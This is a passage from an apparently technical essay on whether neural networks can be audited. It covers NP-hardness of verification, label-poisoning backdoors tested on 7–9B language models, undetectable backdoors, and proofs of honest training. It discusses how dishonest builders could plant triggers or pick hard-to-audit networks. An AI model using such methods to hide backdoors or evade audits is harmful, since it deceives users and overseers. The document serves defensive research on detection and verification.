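Hardness proofs concern the worst networks in a class, and training may never produce those. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a theorem to this effect about learning, for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. The training procedure turns labelled examples into a model, and anyone can test whether the model's backdoor fires on a given input. Together, these two steps learn the rule that defines the triggers.

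If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, an attacker can't install it by training a model on labelled examples. If an attacker does install a rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the training and recover it. Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a learning-with-rounding problem.

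Likewise, if no efficient algorithm can learn the triangle waves from noisy random examples, no efficient training run on such examples will find them.

Verification has no such protection, because regression on examples from a cut network returns that network. Ordinary training can therefore produce every member of a class that is NP-hard to check. How often training produces difficult members in practice is an empirical question. The best tool in the 2026 competition solved 94% of the tasks, which is encouraging, but the organizers and entrants chose tasks that at least some tools could solve.

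Small trained networks can also be hard to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. For one with 432 parameters, the center would consider it a major research breakthrough to derive from its weights an estimate that matched random sampling. This is a different task from checking a bound, but its difficulty suggests that neither small size nor ordinary training makes a network easy to understand.

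A dishonest builder can set the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, and Kaneko's theorem covers neither case. The builder can then look for the network in the class that is hardest to audit. Cryptography provides puzzles whose makers know the solution, and the translation from 3-SAT turns them into bound questions about networks with one hidden layer. An auditor who relies on trained networks being easier to audit therefore needs some assurance that the network came from training.

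### Exact answers and tolerances

Whether accepting an approximate answer makes auditing easier depends on the kind of error allowed. Allowing error in the size of the maximum does not help in the worst case, as the cut networks showed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* also proves that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer.

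Auditing becomes much easier if failures on a small share of inputs are tolerable, because random tests are then enough unless the failures are very rare. An auditor who has the network's weights may do better. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes algorithms that estimate a network's average output from its weights (an MLP is a plain layered network). On ReLU networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the best of these algorithms beat random sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation, and their advantage was even larger for rare outputs.

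Random weights are a favorable case because the contributions of many independent weights average out in predictable ways. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks and adversarially chosen ones as open problems. It suggests that solving them probably requires access to the training history or to how the adversary chose the network.

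Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate gives no protection against a builder who knows a failing input and can submit it.

### Useful classes that an auditor can check

Premise 1 is the weakest step, because a class can be useful without containing every network with one hidden layer. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models of the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n),

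where each f_i is a neural network with a single input. Maximizing each f_i separately over a box takes at most 30 × 102 = 3,060 evaluations with 30 inputs and 100 neurons in one hidden layer for each. It remains efficient for any fixed number of hidden layers, since a network with one input and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^h linear pieces.

The tradeoff is that these models cannot represent interactions between inputs. Every additive function of two inputs satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0), but |x₁ − x₂| does not, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Allowing a term for every pair of inputs brings back the full difficulty, because cut networks are sums of such terms.

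Allowing only some pairs can keep the problem easy. If each input interacts only with its neighbors in a row, the cut network is

c₁₂|x₁ − x₂| + c₂₃|x₂ − x₃| + … .

A cut can then separate any selection of neighboring pairs, so the maximum on the unit cube is the sum of the positive weights. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the related task of finding the smallest set of inputs whose values alone guarantee a model's prediction. That task becomes tractable when the interactions are sparse and overlap little.

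For networks with positive output weights, some audits are easy and others are hard. These networks are convex, so a single linear program finds their minimum on a box, but finding their maximum is NP-hard, as the largest-cut example shows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that a convex network's steepest slope is easy to find when a change in the input is measured by the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. The same task is NP-hard for one-hidden-layer networks in general.

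In a convex network with one hidden layer, the slope never decreases as one input increases, so it is greatest when that input is large enough to activate every neuron with a positive weight on it. For the triangle graph, f = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ − x₃| + |x₂ − x₃|, and increasing x₁ gives a maximum slope of 2. By symmetry, the same bound holds for every input, whether it increases or decreases. Changing the inputs by a total of 0.1 therefore changes the output by at most 0.2.

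A builder can also make one particular bound hold by design. For any network g and any bound t, the network

f(x) = t − max(0, t − g(x))

never exceeds t, and it equals g wherever g respects the bound. An auditor can confirm this from the last two layers without analyzing g. The clipped networks include every function that would have passed the audit, so for this one property the builder gives up nothing useful.

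Clipping works only for a bound fixed in advance. For any s below that bound, f stays at or below s exactly when g does, so checking this for f is as hard as checking it for g. Clipping also does not correct mistakes. If g returns 9 where the right answer is 3 and the bound is 5, f returns 5. Many properties, such as giving the same label to two versions of a picture, are not bounds on a single output.

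A dishonest builder gains little from classes like these. The auditor can see from the weights whether each part of a model reads only one input, or whether all the output weights are positive, and can reject any network that falls outside the class. Every network inside the class is easy to check for the property in question. The weights do not show, however, whether a network was trained honestly.

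### Models delivered with a proof

A builder can also supply a network together with a proof that it has the required property. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, to check the proof for the unsatisfiable three-clause formula, the auditor only has to substitute the two slopes of ½. If a larger proof divides the inputs into 10,000 cases, she has to check 10,000 linear bounds and confirm that the cases cover every input, but she does not have to search for the cases or the slopes.

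This limits what a dishonest builder can do. She can still choose the worst network in the class, but a false bound has no valid proof, so the auditor will always reject it. Checking a proof is efficient in the length of the proof.

Honest builders may be unable to prove true bounds on their networks. Unless NP = coNP, some true bounds have no short proof, and even a short proof can be hard to find. But a builder, unlike an auditor, can train a different network. Certified training does this by favoring weights for which simple proofs work. NP-hardness means that no efficient method succeeds for every network, but a builder needs only one network that is accurate enough and has a proof.

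A valid proof of robustness also rules out some kinds of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor in a robust training method would produce models that look robust to every efficient test, although a small change to any input can flip their answer. These models have no valid proof of robustness, so a procedure that produced proofs for the honest models would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. No efficient procedure can therefore produce such proofs from the weights alone. A builder might still produce them by using information from training that the weights do not reveal.

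Information about a model's origin can also help the defender in other ways. In the circuit construction of Christiano and colleagues, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests studying versions of the game where the defender can see how the attacker arrived at the function, much as a developer can observe training.

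Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss proofs that a trainer ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. These proofs must cover the random numbers as well as the computation. The client could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly if at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Both sides must also agree on the algorithm, and a client who hires a trainer for its expertise may not be able to specify one.
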